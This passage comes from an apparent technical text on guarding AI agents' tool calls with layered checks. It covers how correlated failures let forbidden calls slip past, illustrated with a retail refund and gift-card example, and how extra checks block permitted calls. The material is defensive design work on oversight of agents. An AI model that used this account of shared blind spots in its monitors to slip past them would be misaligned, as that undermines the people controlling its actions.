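| 1% | 1.16% | 1.01% |
| 2.5% | 2.56% | 2.50% |
| 5% | 5% | 5% |

If one in five of each check's misses has a cause that both checks share, the pair lets through more than four times as many forbidden calls as it would if their misses were independent. Adding a third check that relies on the same fact hardly helps.

In the retail example, the gateway and the refund tool can fail for the same reason if both read a delayed copy of Garcia's profile that still lists the removed gift card. The same is true if both use the loose formula that looks only for the text "gift_card", even if one evaluates it with a solver and the other with a rule engine. A second data source or a second author therefore helps the shop more than a second engine. For example, the refund tool can read the main database inside its transaction, and someone who hasn't seen the gateway's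 formula can write the tool's version of Rule B. Similarly, a robot can combine its camera with a contact sensor so that it doesn't depend on a single source.

Each added check can also block permitted calls. Yuan and colleagues found that Aegis wrongly stopped 1.2% of harmless calls. Two checks with that error rate would together stop 2.4% if their mistakes didn't overlap. A second check that depends on the same facts as the first can therefore block more legitimate refunds while preventing few additional forbidden ones.
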